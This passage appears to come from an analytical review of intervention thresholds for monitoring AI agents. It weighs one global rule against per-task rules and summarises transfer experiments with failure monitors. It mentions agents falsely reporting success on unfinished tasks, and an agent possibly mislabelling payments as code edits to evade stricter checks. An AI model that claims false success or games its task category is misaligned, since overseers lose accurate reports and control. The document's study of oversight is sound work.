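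Nobody can reliably tell a 0.1 per cent risk from a 0.3 per cent risk by looking at a single deletion, and an organisation may never record enough failures to estimate risks this small. For actions like these, the class of action is therefore a more practical signal than a failure score. A rule that pauses every deletion of data without a verified backup can be applied without estimating *q*, and a program can check for the backup before interrupting anyone.

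## Whether one rule can fit every task

No single threshold suits both the engineer's failed software test (46 per cent) and her large deletion (0.14 per cent). One rule might still fit every task, because a rule includes more than a threshold.

### Four things that might generalise

An organisation could try to reuse four things from one task to the next: the principle behind the rule, the signal, the threshold and the response.

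The principle of intervening when the expected gain is positive can hold for every task, because a change in the risks, the losses or the chances of rescue only changes the numbers in the calculation. It applies so widely partly because it gives a supervisor so little guidance. To use it, she needs estimates of those numbers, and somebody has to measure different losses, such as a lost folder and a late report, on the same scale.

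Signals transfer less well between tasks. Some exist only in certain kinds of work. Failed tests can signal trouble with a coding agent, but an agent that pays invoices usually has no tests. Other signals exist in every task but change meaning. Deng found that step count was associated with success in one agent and failure in another. A signal that accumulates can also become useless as runs get longer. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) examined triggers that fire when a modelled score for an agent's negative affect, something like frustration, passes a threshold. In five recorded runs, the score accumulated without recovering, so a trigger meant to pick out a bad moment stayed on.

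The best threshold for intervening can differ between tasks even when the signal and the response stay the same. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that calls in a human expert after a set number of failures. The agent always succeeded at making a wooden sword with any limit up to five, but its success rate at making a stone pickaxe, a more complex task, fell sharply when the limit went above three. A threshold that suits a program may also not suit a person, since the language models that Teo and colleagues tested stepped in earlier and more often than people did with the same student.

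Vasudev and colleagues tried changing their monitor's response, replacing its standard warning with a short explanation tailored to the run. On the same trivia questions, this raised one agent's success rate from 49.7 to 54.0 per cent but lowered another's from 36.7 to 24.7 per cent. Both agents did better with no monitor. The comparison is between agents rather than tasks, but an organisation that wants one response for everything will usually have several agents.

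### Three tasks and one threshold

To see how much a wrong threshold matters, suppose an organisation has agents doing three kinds of work. It measures every loss in units of one failed code edit, and each intervention uses supervisor attention worth 0.05 units (*c*). As before, ρ is the chance that intervening saves a failing run, and δ is the chance that it spoils a good one. *L* is the loss a rescue avoids, and *K* is the loss from a spoiled run. The numbers are invented, except for the recovery and disruption rates in the last row, which come from the household-chores pilot and are used here as plausible values.

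| Task | ρ | δ | *L* | *K* | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible code edits | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Payments | 0.8 | 0.1 | 20 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Long, easily derailed run | 0.12 | 0.56 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |

The last column comes from the formula for a single alarm. For payments, the value is (0.1 × 1 + 0.05) ÷ (0.8 × 20 + 0.1 × 1), or a little under 0.01.

Suppose the organisation tells its supervisors to intervene whenever the chance of failure is above 0.5. With code edits, they will fail to interrupt runs with a risk between 0.36 and 0.5, which they should have interrupted. This hardly matters, since even at 0.5 an intervention would gain only 0.10 units on average. With payments, they will let through one that has a 0.1 chance of being wrong, although checking it would save about 1.5 units. With the long run, they will intervene when the risk is 0.7 and make things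 worse by about 0.13 units on average.

A fair test of a global rule should use the best single threshold available, and 0.5 is a poor choice. If the three kinds of work are equally common and every level of risk is equally likely, the best single threshold is about 0.06. Over one run of each kind, it produces a loss 0.29 units higher than three separate thresholds would, compared with 2.0 units higher for 0.5. A better single threshold therefore avoids most of the extra loss. But 0.24 of the remaining 0.29 units comes from the long run, because the payments pull the threshold so low that supervisors interrupt nearly every long run.

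### The argument against a global rule

The general argument has two premises and two conclusions.

1. The best threshold for a task depends on how interventions work there and on what is at stake.
2. Tasks differ in these respects.
3. So the best threshold differs between tasks.
4. So any single threshold is wrong for some of them.

The first premise follows from the formula, but higher stakes alone don't justify a lower threshold. If every loss and the value of the attention used are ten times as large, the threshold stays the same. When little attention is needed, the threshold depends only on the ratio of ρ*L* to δ*K*, which is 160 for payments, 2.5 for code edits and about 0.2 for the long run. A database migration has high stakes, but a badly timed stop can corrupt the data, so *K* may be as high as *L*.

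The second premise is empirical, and the evidence for it is stronger for some quantities than for others. Stakes almost certainly differ between tasks, but experiments can't prove it because the researchers choose the stakes themselves. Zhang and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong answer to a reasoning problem at half the reward for a right one, and made the penalty for failing a household chore equal to the reward for completing it. The chance of rescuing a failing run clearly depends on who intervenes. In their simulated household, an expert planner could save many runs that the agent was about to lose. When they instead prompted the agent's own model to reflect or replan, no prompt beat letting the agent continue in more than one of eight situations. Nobody has comparable figures for human supervisors across several kinds of work, so for people the premise is still an inference, though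 a fairly safe one.

The step from 3 to 4 is valid, but "wrong" can mean only slightly worse. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, a limit of three failures would have kept success rates for both the sword and the pickaxe at or near their best, though it would have used more of the expert's time on the sword. If needless interventions only take up supervisors' attention, an organisation can set one threshold to suit its most demanding task and accept some wasted attention on the others. This no longer works if interventions also disrupt runs that would have succeeded, because intervening too often and too rarely can then both cause failures. It also doesn't work if there are too many agents for the available supervisors. An argument against a global rule therefore needs one of these conditions as a further premise, and an organisation with many agents will probably meet at least the second.

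### Does a calibrated risk score remove the problem?

Defenders of a single threshold can reasonably reply that, if the failure score is calibrated, a task doesn't need a lower threshold just because it fails more often. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 30 per cent of all the runs that score 0.3 fail. Suppose one kind of task fails 10 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent. Runs of the second kind already get higher scores, so the same threshold will trigger more interventions there. If ρ, δ, *L*, *K* and *c* are the same for both, the formula gives both the same threshold, and no other threshold does better.

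A rule based on the chance that a run will fail if left alone does not need to vary just because some tasks fail more often than others, or because agents differ in how often they recover by themselves. A good estimate of that chance already accounts for both. Duan and colleagues found that agents fixed 54.8 per cent of their errors on desktop tasks but 32.8 per cent on web tasks. Different models did the two sets of tasks, so the gap may not be due to the tasks. On shared desktop tasks, though, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 43.8 per cent of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 64.4 per cent. Duan and colleagues do use a separate threshold for each model, but they chose those thresholds to predict recovery, not to decide which interventions are worthwhile. The thresholds may only be correcting scores that run too high or too low.

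Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which a controller can use the failure probability alone to decide when to call a helper. They assume the helper is always right. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −0.5, and calling the helper subtracts 0.1. If the agent's chance of failure is *q*, letting it continue scores 1 − 1.5*q* on average and calling the helper scores 0.9, so the controller should call whenever *q* is above 1/15. The same threshold fits both of their reasoning tests, one on mathematics and one on questions that require combining several facts.

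It fits both because the researchers gave both the same costs. With the costs they chose for household chores (1 for a failure and 0.05 for a call, ignoring the small charge for each step), the threshold for the same perfect helper would be 1/40. One threshold is optimal if effects and costs are equal, so the reply doesn't rebut the argument against a global rule, which was that they aren't equal. In the three-task example, a threshold of 0.5 would do just as badly even if the supervisors knew every run's risk exactly. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a review of 50 works, reports a similar result for systems that pass hard cases from one model to another: "plain confidence thresholds suffice only under restrictive conditions".

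Calibration can also fail to improve decisions within a single kind of task. Zhang and colleagues corrected an agent's confidence scores, reducing their average calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006. After they chose new thresholds, the controller still lost 0.318 units of value per decision compared with the best available choice, exactly as much as before. The correction changed the scores but not their order, so any threshold on the new scores divided the situations in a way that a threshold on the old scores could have.

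The most useful form of calibration corrects each kind of task separately, and this result doesn't count against it. If a raw score of 0.7 means a 40 per cent chance of failure in coding and 80 per cent in web research, separate corrections change the order of the pooled scores and give a common threshold the same meaning in both. However, someone has to sort the tasks by kind and collect enough finished runs of each. An organisation that does this can use one threshold, but it still treats its tasks differently when it calibrates the scores.

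A correction derived from one kind of task may do harm on another. On household chores, Vasudev and colleagues' agents did slightly worse with corrected scores than with raw ones in five of six comparisons. The researchers attribute this to deriving the correction from question answering, but elsewhere in the paper they say they derived it from household tasks. The differences were all under two percentage points, so they are only weak evidence of harm.

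### What a single rule has going for it

A tired supervisor can remember a single threshold for pausing a run, and an auditor can check from the logs whether the harness paused every run above it without first classifying the tasks. These advantages matter more than they may seem to, because people are inconsistent without a fixed rule. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, three trained annotators used the same written guidelines to mark where someone should have intervened in an agent's run. They agreed only slightly more often than chance on the moment, and not at all on the type of intervention. Supervisors who must judge both the type of task and the right moment would probably differ at least as much. A fixed threshold may be wrong, but the error can be found because it is the same for every supervisor.

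Scarce data is a stronger reason to use one rule for every task. Suppose an organisation has 20 kinds of task and has seen supervisors intervene in three failing runs of each. If intervening saves half of such runs, then about one kind of task in eight will show no rescues by chance. A separate rule for that kind, based on its three runs, would be never to intervene. Pooling all 60 runs gives a much steadier estimate. Even if that estimate is somewhat off for every kind of task, it can do less harm than 20 estimates that mostly reflect luck.

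Zhang and colleagues ran 26 small experiments on household chores. When they chose the type of decision rule separately for each experiment, using between 4 and 20 past situations, they lost 0.110 units per decision. When they used one type of rule throughout, they lost 0.069. They still tuned the thresholds separately, so this supports sharing only part of a rule, and all the experiments used the same kind of chores.

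A simple rule can also match a sophisticated one that predicts only failure. On trivia questions, Vasudev and colleagues compared their trained monitor with a rule that allowed interventions only after step 5. One agent answered 53 per cent correctly under the simple rule, 54 per cent with the monitor at its best threshold, and 57 per cent when left alone. In a second set of household experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that intervening every time lost slightly less than using a threshold on the failure score (0.263 units against 0.286). A controller that had learned from the results of interventions lost only 0.088, but that kind of learning takes data that most organisations don't have yet.

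Separate thresholds also require a person or system to classify each task. If an agent describes a payment as a change to a script, and the harness accepts that description, the threshold rises from 0.01 to 0.36. The agent may do this without intending to, because training that rewards uninterrupted runs can favour descriptions that lead to the laxer threshold. A global rule avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the task's category. In the three-task example, though, the harness would have to mistake payments for code edits about 30 per cent of the time before separate thresholds did worse than the best single one. Ordinary classification errors are therefore unlikely to make a single threshold the better choice, but systematic evasion could.

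### Fixed prohibitions and variable thresholds

Moghaddam and Alipour call rules "inspectable but brittle under shift", while policies learned from data can suit the situation better but are harder to vouch for. An organisation can get some of the advantages of both by applying a few prohibitions everywhere and letting thresholds vary for everything else.

One example is an imagined factory aisle that people share with delivery robots. A fixed formula sets each robot's distance from a worker by adding a set margin, the error in tracking her position and the error in predicting where she will go. The robot also waits before changing the distance, so that it doesn't lurch back and forth. An auditor can read this rule. A learned policy determines when the robot explains a move, asks a question or lets another robot go first, because the value of each depends on who is there. The system is untested,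 and its rule governs how robots move around people, not when a supervisor should step in. But the example shows that a fixed rule can produce different results for different people, since the same formula makes the robot keep farther away from a technician whose movements it can't predict.

An action is a natural candidate for prohibition when the best threshold for intervening is below any risk that a human supervisor could reliably estimate. Deleting data without a verified backup is one example, whether the agent is tidying a disk or migrating a database. Because the action should be prohibited in both cases, the organisation loses little by using one rule, and nobody can relax that rule by describing the task differently.

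A prohibition that makes sense for one task can be wrong for another. Vasudev and colleagues found that on trivia questions, all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent often had the right answer already. They recommend forbidding interventions that early. An organisation that applied this advice to payments could not stop an agent whose first command sends the money. The list of prohibitions should therefore be short, and each one needs a reason that holds for every task it covers.

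### Which type of task is it?

Variable thresholds depend on assigning each task to one type, but some tasks fit several. Suppose an agent spends three hours moving a company's billing records to a new database, entirely by editing code. The task is both a set of code edits, with a threshold of 0.36, and a long run that is easy to derail, with a threshold of 0.90. It arguably also belongs with payments, at 0.01, since a mistake could charge thousands of customers the wrong amount. If the run has a 50 per cent chance of failing, the supervisor should intervene under the thresholds for code edits and payments, but not under the threshold for long runs.

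Any individual case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the frequencies don't show which class applies. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. John Venn discussed it in the nineteenth century, and Hans Reichenbach later named it. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, gives an example from the debate about fair algorithms. A program gives Emily, a white woman of 20, a risk score of 8. Among people with that score, the predicted outcome occurs for 80 per cent of white people, 80 per cent of 20-year-olds, 67.5 per cent of women, and 70 per cent of white women of 20. The program is calibrated by race and by age, but this doesn't settle what Emily's score of 8 means.

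Hu's concern is fairness to people, which database migrations don't raise, but the arithmetic is the same. She also shows that more calibration can't fully solve the problem, because if a program makes any errors, one can group the cases it got wrong, and it is badly calibrated within that group. Calibrating a program for many overlapping groups at once improves its predictions, but an imperfect program will always be badly calibrated for some groups. The usual advice is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For the billing migration, that might be earlier migrations of the same records by the same version of the agent, and there may have been only one.

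*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) replies that "the reference class problem is not actually a problem". Different prediction methods are calibrated on different sets of cases, so people can choose a method that is calibrated on the sets they care about. This is a reasonable answer for an organisation, since it wants good results over many runs and doesn't need the one true probability for this run. But it still has to decide which sets it cares about. If it calibrates over all database work, the estimates can be right on average but far too low for billing. An organisation with a global rule makes this choice by default, because the rule puts the migration in the widest set, which is everything the organisation's agents do.

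The supervisor can combine numbers from different classes. She can take ρ and δ from long runs, since they describe how such runs respond to interruption, and *L* from payments, since a mistake would do as much harm as one there. With *K* = 1, the threshold is about 0.21, which differs from the threshold for each of the three classes. If a half-finished migration would be as harmful as a faulty one, *K* is 20 as well and the threshold rises to about 0.83. For this task, she most needs to find out what happens to the billing records if she stops the agent halfway.

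## What experiments show about moving a rule between tasks

The thresholds for code edits, payments and long runs came from a formula and mostly invented numbers. Several groups have tested directly whether a rule works across tasks, by building a monitor or choosing a threshold on one set of tasks and then using it on another. All the experiments described here test programs that watch agents, with no human supervisor. The results still matter to a supervisor who relies on alarms from such programs, though they can't show how well she would respond to an alarm.

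### One monitor on three kinds of task

Vasudev and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, using three agents built on the language models Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. The tasks were 100 trivia questions from HotPotQA, which require combining facts from several articles; 30 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that search the web and use tools; and 202 household chores from ALFWorld. They repeated each set of tasks two or three times.

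The monitor was trained on 7,636 steps from HotPotQA and GAIA runs, with no household runs in its training data. At the threshold of 0.6, a program again undid a step or added a warning, up to three times per run. Each response was tested with the monitor's raw estimates and with estimates corrected for overconfidence, giving four versions. The table shows each agent's success rate without intervention, followed by the change in percentage points under the best of the four versions.

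| Agent | Trivia (HotPotQA) | Web research (GAIA) | Chores (ALFWorld) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0%, −2.3 | 18.9%, −4.4 | 5.8%, +2.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3%, 0.0 | 34.4%, −3.3 | 14.7%, +1.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0%, −25.5 | 46.7%, −30.0 | 16.1%, +0.5 |

No version of the monitor beat leaving the agent alone on trivia or web research, but the best version helped all three agents slightly on chores. Vasudev and colleagues attribute this to the agents' failure rate, which they say exceeded the break-even level only on chores. MiniMax-M2.1 did so much worse on trivia with the monitor on partly because the interventions used up its limited steps. It gave no answer in 46.1 per cent of runs with the monitor, compared with 3.3 per cent without it.

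None of the thresholds tested made the monitor helpful on trivia. Vasudev and colleagues tried six thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 with Qwen-3-8B, and the success rate ranged from 43 per cent at 0.5 to 54 per cent at 0.7, always below the 57 per cent the agent reached without the monitor. These results don't reliably identify the best threshold, because they rise and fall irregularly and the 0.6 threshold scored 51 per cent here but 54.7 per cent in the main experiment.

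The monitor was also barely better than chance at choosing when to intervene. With random interventions at the monitor's rate, Qwen-3-8B answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly, 2 points fewer than with the monitor. Random intervention at half of all steps lowered the score to 41.7 per cent.

Vasudev and colleagues estimate that, compared with having no monitor, perfect prediction would raise GLM-4.7's trivia score by 4.7 points and MiniMax-M2.1's by 4.0. They take these small gains as evidence that better prediction has little to offer. But the real monitor lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score by at least 25.5 points, so an organisation that insisted on having a monitor would gain at least 29.5 points from a perfect one.

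Allowing only late interventions limited the harm on trivia but removed the gain on chores. With this restriction, Qwen-3-8B succeeded in 4.3 per cent of chore runs when the program undid steps and 5.8 per cent when it gave warnings, compared with up to 7.9 and 8.6 per cent when the program could intervene at any time. The differences are small, but they suggest that the early interventions were the useful ones on chores.

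### Tasks, agents or failure rates?

The losses of MiniMax-M2.1 are too large to be chance, but most of the other changes could be. With only 30 GAIA tasks, the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 12 points or more, so losses of 3 or 4 points there mean little. On chores, the threshold was about 4 points, and the largest gain was 2.8. Vasudev and colleagues call that gain significant, with a p-value of 0.014. However, they also describe a correction for testing several versions, which would require a p-value of 0.0125 or less for four versions, and the 0.014 appears to be uncorrected.

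Some of the published figures disagree with each other. The text gives a gain of 4.7 points from undoing steps on the full set of chores, but the results table gives 2.1. The text also states that no intervention lowered performance on chores, but performance fell by up to 1.3 points in 3 of the 12 combinations of agent and version. The paper prints −4.4 for GLM-4.7 on GAIA, but the published success rates imply −3.3, so the table above uses that figure. The most serious conflict is in the totals for trivia and web research, which list more saved runs than spoiled ones for both Qwen-3-8B and GLM-4.7. Those totals imply that the monitor helped, but the success rates show no gain.

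The pilot's recovery and disruption rates did not carry over well, even to a larger set of similar chores. Qwen-3-8B succeeded alone in 10.7 per cent of the pilot runs but only 5.8 per cent of the full set. The pilot correctly predicted that the monitor would help, but at the lower success rate its figures imply a gain of about 8 percentage points, nearly three times the best measured gain.

It is also hard to tell whether the kind of task or the failure rate made the difference, because the two varied together. The agents failed at 30 to 43 per cent of the trivia questions and 84 to 94 per cent of the chores. Two comparisons partly separate them. Qwen-3-8B failed at 81 per cent of the GAIA tasks, nearly as often as MiniMax-M2.1 failed at chores, but the monitor lowered its score. In a small side experiment, Qwen-3-8B failed at 90 per cent of the software fixes it had to write in one attempt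 without tools. Undoing and retrying lowered its success rate by 2.2 points, and warnings changed nothing. These results suggest that a high failure rate isn't enough for intervention to help, but all these changes are small enough to be noise.

The choice of agent mattered at least as much as the choice of task. On trivia, the best result ranged from no change for GLM-4.7 to a loss of 25.5 points for MiniMax-M2.1, while Qwen-3-8B's best results on the three kinds of task differed by only 7.2 points. With raw estimates, the monitor intervened by undoing steps at similar rates for GLM-4.7 (2.50 times per task) and MiniMax-M2.1 (2.78 times), yet on trivia GLM-4.7 lost no points and MiniMax-M2.1 lost 26. An organisation that replaces the model behind its agent may therefore need to test its intervention rule again, even if the tasks stay the same.

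### What a high AUROC can hide

The monitor ranked a step from a failing run above one from a successful run 94 per cent of the time, which is an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.94. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Vasudev and colleagues measured this on HotPotQA and GAIA tasks excluded from the monitor's training, so the figure does not measure its accuracy on chores.

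The figure may also overstate how well the monitor recognised trouble within a run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that a predictor can get a high AUROC by telling hard tasks from easy ones. Suppose half of all tasks fail 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent. A program that gives every run its task's failure rate as a score, without reading the run, would have an AUROC of 0.90. If we pick a failing run and a successful one at random, 81 per cent of such pairs match a failure on a hard task with a success on an easy one, and the program ranks these correctly. Another 18 per cent are ties, which count as half.

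However, this program cannot predict better than chance which of two runs of the same task will fail, so it would not help a supervisor who already knows that a task is hard and wants to know whether the current attempt is going badly. Vasudev and colleagues tested their monitor on steps from only 21 tasks, so some of its 0.94 score could have come from differences in difficulty between tasks.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that much of the reported performance of failure monitors comes from simple regularities, such as failing runs being longer. Some monitors try to identify the step at which failure became unavoidable. Always choosing the last step, without reading the run, was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time. On failures where replaying the run could confirm the decisive step, this method did little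 better than chance. Such regularities may not hold when the agent changes. Long runs usually failed for SWE-agent but usually succeeded for DunCrew, so a monitor that had learned from SWE-agent to flag long runs would mislead a supervisor of DunCrew.

### The same threshold on two sets of bugs

A threshold can fail on new tasks even when the monitor ranks runs about as well as before. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that averages estimates from five small language models. At step 5 and every three steps after that, the models read a coding agent's last three actions and their results, and a program ends the run if the average reaches the threshold. They chose the threshold on one collection of software bugs, SWE-rebench, aiming to stop no more than 5 per cent of successful runs. They then applied it unchanged to two other collections, SWE-bench Verified and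 SWE-bench Pro, with an agent that used GPT-5.6 Luna.

The program stopped 3 of the 306 runs that would have succeeded on Verified (1.0 per cent) and 40 of the 144 on Pro (27.8 per cent). The monitor's AUROC, measured among runs that had cost similar amounts so far, was almost the same on both (0.62 and 0.61), so an engineer could not have foreseen this difference from the AUROC alone.

Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs contributed to the increase, because each check is another chance to stop a good run. Successful runs had a median of 16 steps on Pro and 13 on Verified, so a typical one had four checks on Pro instead of three. If each check were equally risky, that would raise a 1.0 per cent rate to only about 1.3 per cent. Some runs are much longer than the median, but most of the increase probably has another cause. Liang and colleagues also mention that the monitor may have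 given successful runs on Pro higher failure scores.

Whether the monitor still helped depends on how much a lost fix is worth. Computing cost per fixed bug fell by 4.5 per cent on Verified and 24.2 per cent on Pro, even though the monitor stopped more good runs (40) than bad ones (30) on Pro. It reduced the total cost on Pro by about 45 per cent and the number of fixed bugs by 28 per cent. On Verified, all 425 runs cost $28.44, so the monitor saved about $1.55 and lost three fixes. If an engineer then had to fix even one of those bugs, her time would cost far more than the monitor saved.

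Changing the agent weakened the signal as well. Liang and colleagues had trained the monitor on GPT models, and its AUROC on Verified dropped from 0.62 to 0.56 when the agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6. They chose a new threshold for Claude from 76 of its successful runs, drawn from both collections. With that threshold, the program stopped no runs on Verified. On Pro, it stopped 21 of 106 failing runs and 9 of 107 successful ones.

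### Two agents that fail in different ways

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) compared two agents that control a desktop computer. Both attempted the same 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, in programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. The stronger agent, built on qwen3.7-plus, completed 290, while the weaker one, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 113.

The weaker agent tended to fail by looping. It returned to the same screens and repeated the same actions, and 147 of its runs reached the 100-step limit. The stronger agent tended to fail by confabulating, or reporting success on a task it had not completed. It did this in 64 of its 71 failures and never declared that it had failed. Signs of repetition predicted the weaker agent's failures fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77, but were not among the best signals for the stronger agent. The best single signal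 for the stronger agent was the amount of text it produced, with an AUROC of 0.80.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the general approach of watching what an agent does and calibrating on its successful runs carries over. They don't claim this for any particular set of signals or threshold. Their data give more reason to doubt that a threshold carries over than that a set of signals does. The amount of text also predicted the weaker agent's failures, scoring 0.82, better than any sign of repetition did, so an engineer could have used the same signal for both agents.

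A threshold shared by both agents would have been harder to justify. An alarm at step 40 would go off in 6.9 per cent of the stronger agent's successful runs and in at least 13 per cent of the weaker agent's, since 15 of the weaker agent's successful runs reached step 100.

Refitting a monitor for a new agent may not be enough either. For the stronger agent, Kumar and colleagues combined eight signals into a score with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the amount of text and the number of steps alone. When they refitted the combination for the weaker agent, it scored 0.77, slightly below the 0.78 for text and steps alone. The monitor had only 113 successful runs from which to learn the weaker agent's normal behaviour.

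Kumar and colleagues also kept their monitor fixed when they replaced the stronger agent's planning model with Claude Opus 5. The monitor's AUROC dropped to 0.72 and its false alarm rate tripled. The new planner seems to have worked mainly on tasks that the original agent had failed, so harder tasks may explain part of the change.

Even with one agent, a single threshold worked unevenly across applications. At a setting meant to keep false alarms below 10 per cent overall, the monitor caught 17 of 28 failures in tasks that involved several applications, 2 of 9 in the browser, and none of 5 in the document editor and media player. Most of the failures it missed were short runs in which the agent confidently reported success. The false alarm rate was about 11 per cent for tasks with several applications and 3 per cent for the browser. These counts are small, but they show that an overall limit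 on false alarms doesn't guarantee the same limit for each kind of task.

The response to the alarm appears to have been useful. Kumar and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 as the supervisor, which could respond to an alarm by adding a short correction or forcing a new plan, at most twice per run. When they reran 70 of the failed tasks with this supervisor, the agent completed 23, a recovery rate of 33 per cent. They also reran the 46 successful tasks that had triggered false alarms, and 8 failed. Assuming the other successes would have stayed successful, the disruption rate is about 3 per cent and the break-even failure rate is about 8 per cent, below the agent's actual failure rate of 20 per cent.

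Kumar and colleagues caution that 13 of the 23 rescues could be due to rerunning alone. Without those 13, the break-even rate would be about 16 per cent, still below the actual failure rate. So an agent that usually succeeds can benefit from intervention if the response is good enough, which would be hard to guess from the trivia results of Vasudev and colleagues.

### A separate threshold for each combination

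The method in *SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) requires different thresholds. It monitors language models that reason at length before answering, not agents that use tools. About every 256 tokens, a fast model called Jev reads the reasoning so far and estimates the probability *p* that a given statement is true, such as that the reasoning has reached an answer and keeps checking it without any specific remaining concern.

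A program converts each estimate into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and adds it to a running total, which it resets to zero whenever the total would become negative. Once the total is positive, the program inserts a reminder into the reasoning and resets the total to zero. If the total then reaches the threshold, the program ends the reasoning and makes the model respond.

Qian and colleagues used this method to stop two reasoning models from overthinking and to make them decline questions that have no answer. For each combination of model and purpose, they tried a range of thresholds on calibration questions and chose the lowest of those that spoiled the fewest correct responses.

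| Purpose | Threshold for Qwen3-8B | Threshold for R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Stop overthinking | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Decline unanswerable questions | 4 | 3 |

A single estimate of 56 per cent after the reminder is enough to reach a threshold of 0.25, while reaching a threshold of 4 requires one estimate of 98 per cent or several weaker ones.

With these thresholds, the program shortened reasoning by 36 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 16 per cent for the Llama model, while average accuracy rose slightly. The share of unanswerable questions that the models declined rose from 70.5 to 87.2 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 38.2 to 59.4 per cent for the Llama model. But both models also wrongly declined more questions that did have an answer, with the rate rising from 2.4 to 8.0 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 2.1 to 4.8 per cent for the Llama model.

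Each threshold stayed fixed across several sets of test questions, so the experiment partly tests whether a rule transfers between tasks. The threshold for overthinking held up fairly well. On five sets, from school arithmetic to graduate-level science, Qwen3-8B used 17 to 46 per cent fewer tokens. Its accuracy fell on two of them, and the larger drop, 5 percentage points, came from only two questions out of 40.

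The benefit for unanswerable questions was less consistent. The share that the Llama model declined rose from 28 to 70 per cent on one set, but only from 48 to 49 per cent on another with the same threshold.

Qian and colleagues argue that no single threshold suits every setting, but did not test a shared one. Their thresholds range from 0.25 to 4, so a shared one would probably do worse for some combinations. The experiment doesn't show how much worse, and the calibration could have picked quite different thresholds that perform almost equally well.

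### Where predictions carried over

Other studies give more encouraging results, mostly for new agents on familiar tasks. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) used recorded runs of ten coding agents on the same 500 bugs to train a predictor on some agents and test it on others. The method makes a decision once the predictor is 95 per cent confident that a run will succeed or fail.

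For most pairs of unseen agents, the gap between the predictor's stated confidence and actual results was similar, typically differing by 1.8 percentage points for predicted successes and 3.9 for predicted failures. Two larger errors persisted under every check. The predictor was about 14 points too confident when it expected GPT-5 mini to succeed, and 11 points too confident when it expected Claude Opus 4.6 to fail. So one threshold may serve many agents that do the same work, but an engineer should still check it on each new agent. Cao could not establish whether the errors also occur on a second benchmark, where the predictor never became confident enough about GPT-5 mini to make a decision.

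In *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), a program learned the usual sequences of steps from one model's runs and used them to predict another model's failures on the same customer-service tasks. The average AUROC across pairs of different models was at least 0.68 in each of three areas. This was 0.05 to 0.15 lower than when the program predicted failures of the model it had learned from.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that a detector of false claims of success had an AUROC of 0.69 when moved between airline and retail customer service without retraining. The researchers concluded that it relied partly on words specific to each area and needed recalibration. In both studies, the monitor still ranked runs better than chance after the move. But AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so these results can't show whether an alarm threshold chosen for airline bookings would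 suit retail returns.

A human supervisor might compensate for a badly placed threshold by noticing that most alarms on a new kind of task are false. She might also learn to ignore the alarms, including the few that matter. An organisation would have to test its supervisors on the new tasks to find out which happens.

The table lists what the researchers moved between tasks and what still worked afterwards. "Signal" is how well the monitor ranked runs, "threshold" is whether the alarm level still behaved as intended, and "benefit" is whether acting on the alarm still helped.

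| What moved | From and to | Signal | Threshold | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor and threshold of 0.6 (Vasudev and colleagues) | Trivia and web research to chores | Not reported | No separate test | No gain before the move, a small and uncertain gain after it |
| Rule against early intervention (Vasudev and colleagues) | Trivia to chores | Not applicable | Not applicable | No, it removed the gain |
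| Monitor and threshold (Liang and colleagues) | One set of bugs to two others | Weak but similar on both | Held on one, failed on the other | Lower cost per fix on both, many lost fixes on one |
| Monitor with a new threshold (Liang and colleagues) | GPT to Claude agents | Weaker | Chosen again | On one of two sets of bugs |
| Monitor and threshold (Kumar and colleagues) | Original planner to a stronger one | Weaker | No, false alarms tripled | Not tested |
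| Combined score, fitted again (Kumar and colleagues) | Stronger to weaker desktop agent | Single signals yes, the combination no | Not tested | Not tested |
| Threshold for overthinking (Qian and colleagues) | Calibration questions to five other sets | No separate test | Mostly | Yes on average |
| Threshold for unanswerable questions (Qian and colleagues) | Calibration questions to two other sets | No separate test | More false refusals in three of four cases | In three of four cases |
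| Predictor and threshold of 0.95 (Cao) | Known to unseen coding agents, same bugs | No separate test | Similar for most agents, with two clear exceptions | Not tested |
| Learned sequences of steps (*Automata from Agent Traces*) | One model to another, same tasks | Partly | Not tested | Not tested |
| Detector of false success (*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*) | Between airline and retail service | Partly | Needs new calibration | Not tested |

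## Operating regimes and how to condition a rule on them

The transfer experiments mostly moved a rule from one set of tasks to another, but the same intervention can both help and hurt within a single set. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent do simulated household chores. In some runs, they replaced one description of the agent's surroundings with the one from two actions earlier. They continued each run twice from the same point, once with a program making the agent look around again, which they call a refresh, and once without. No human supervised the runs.

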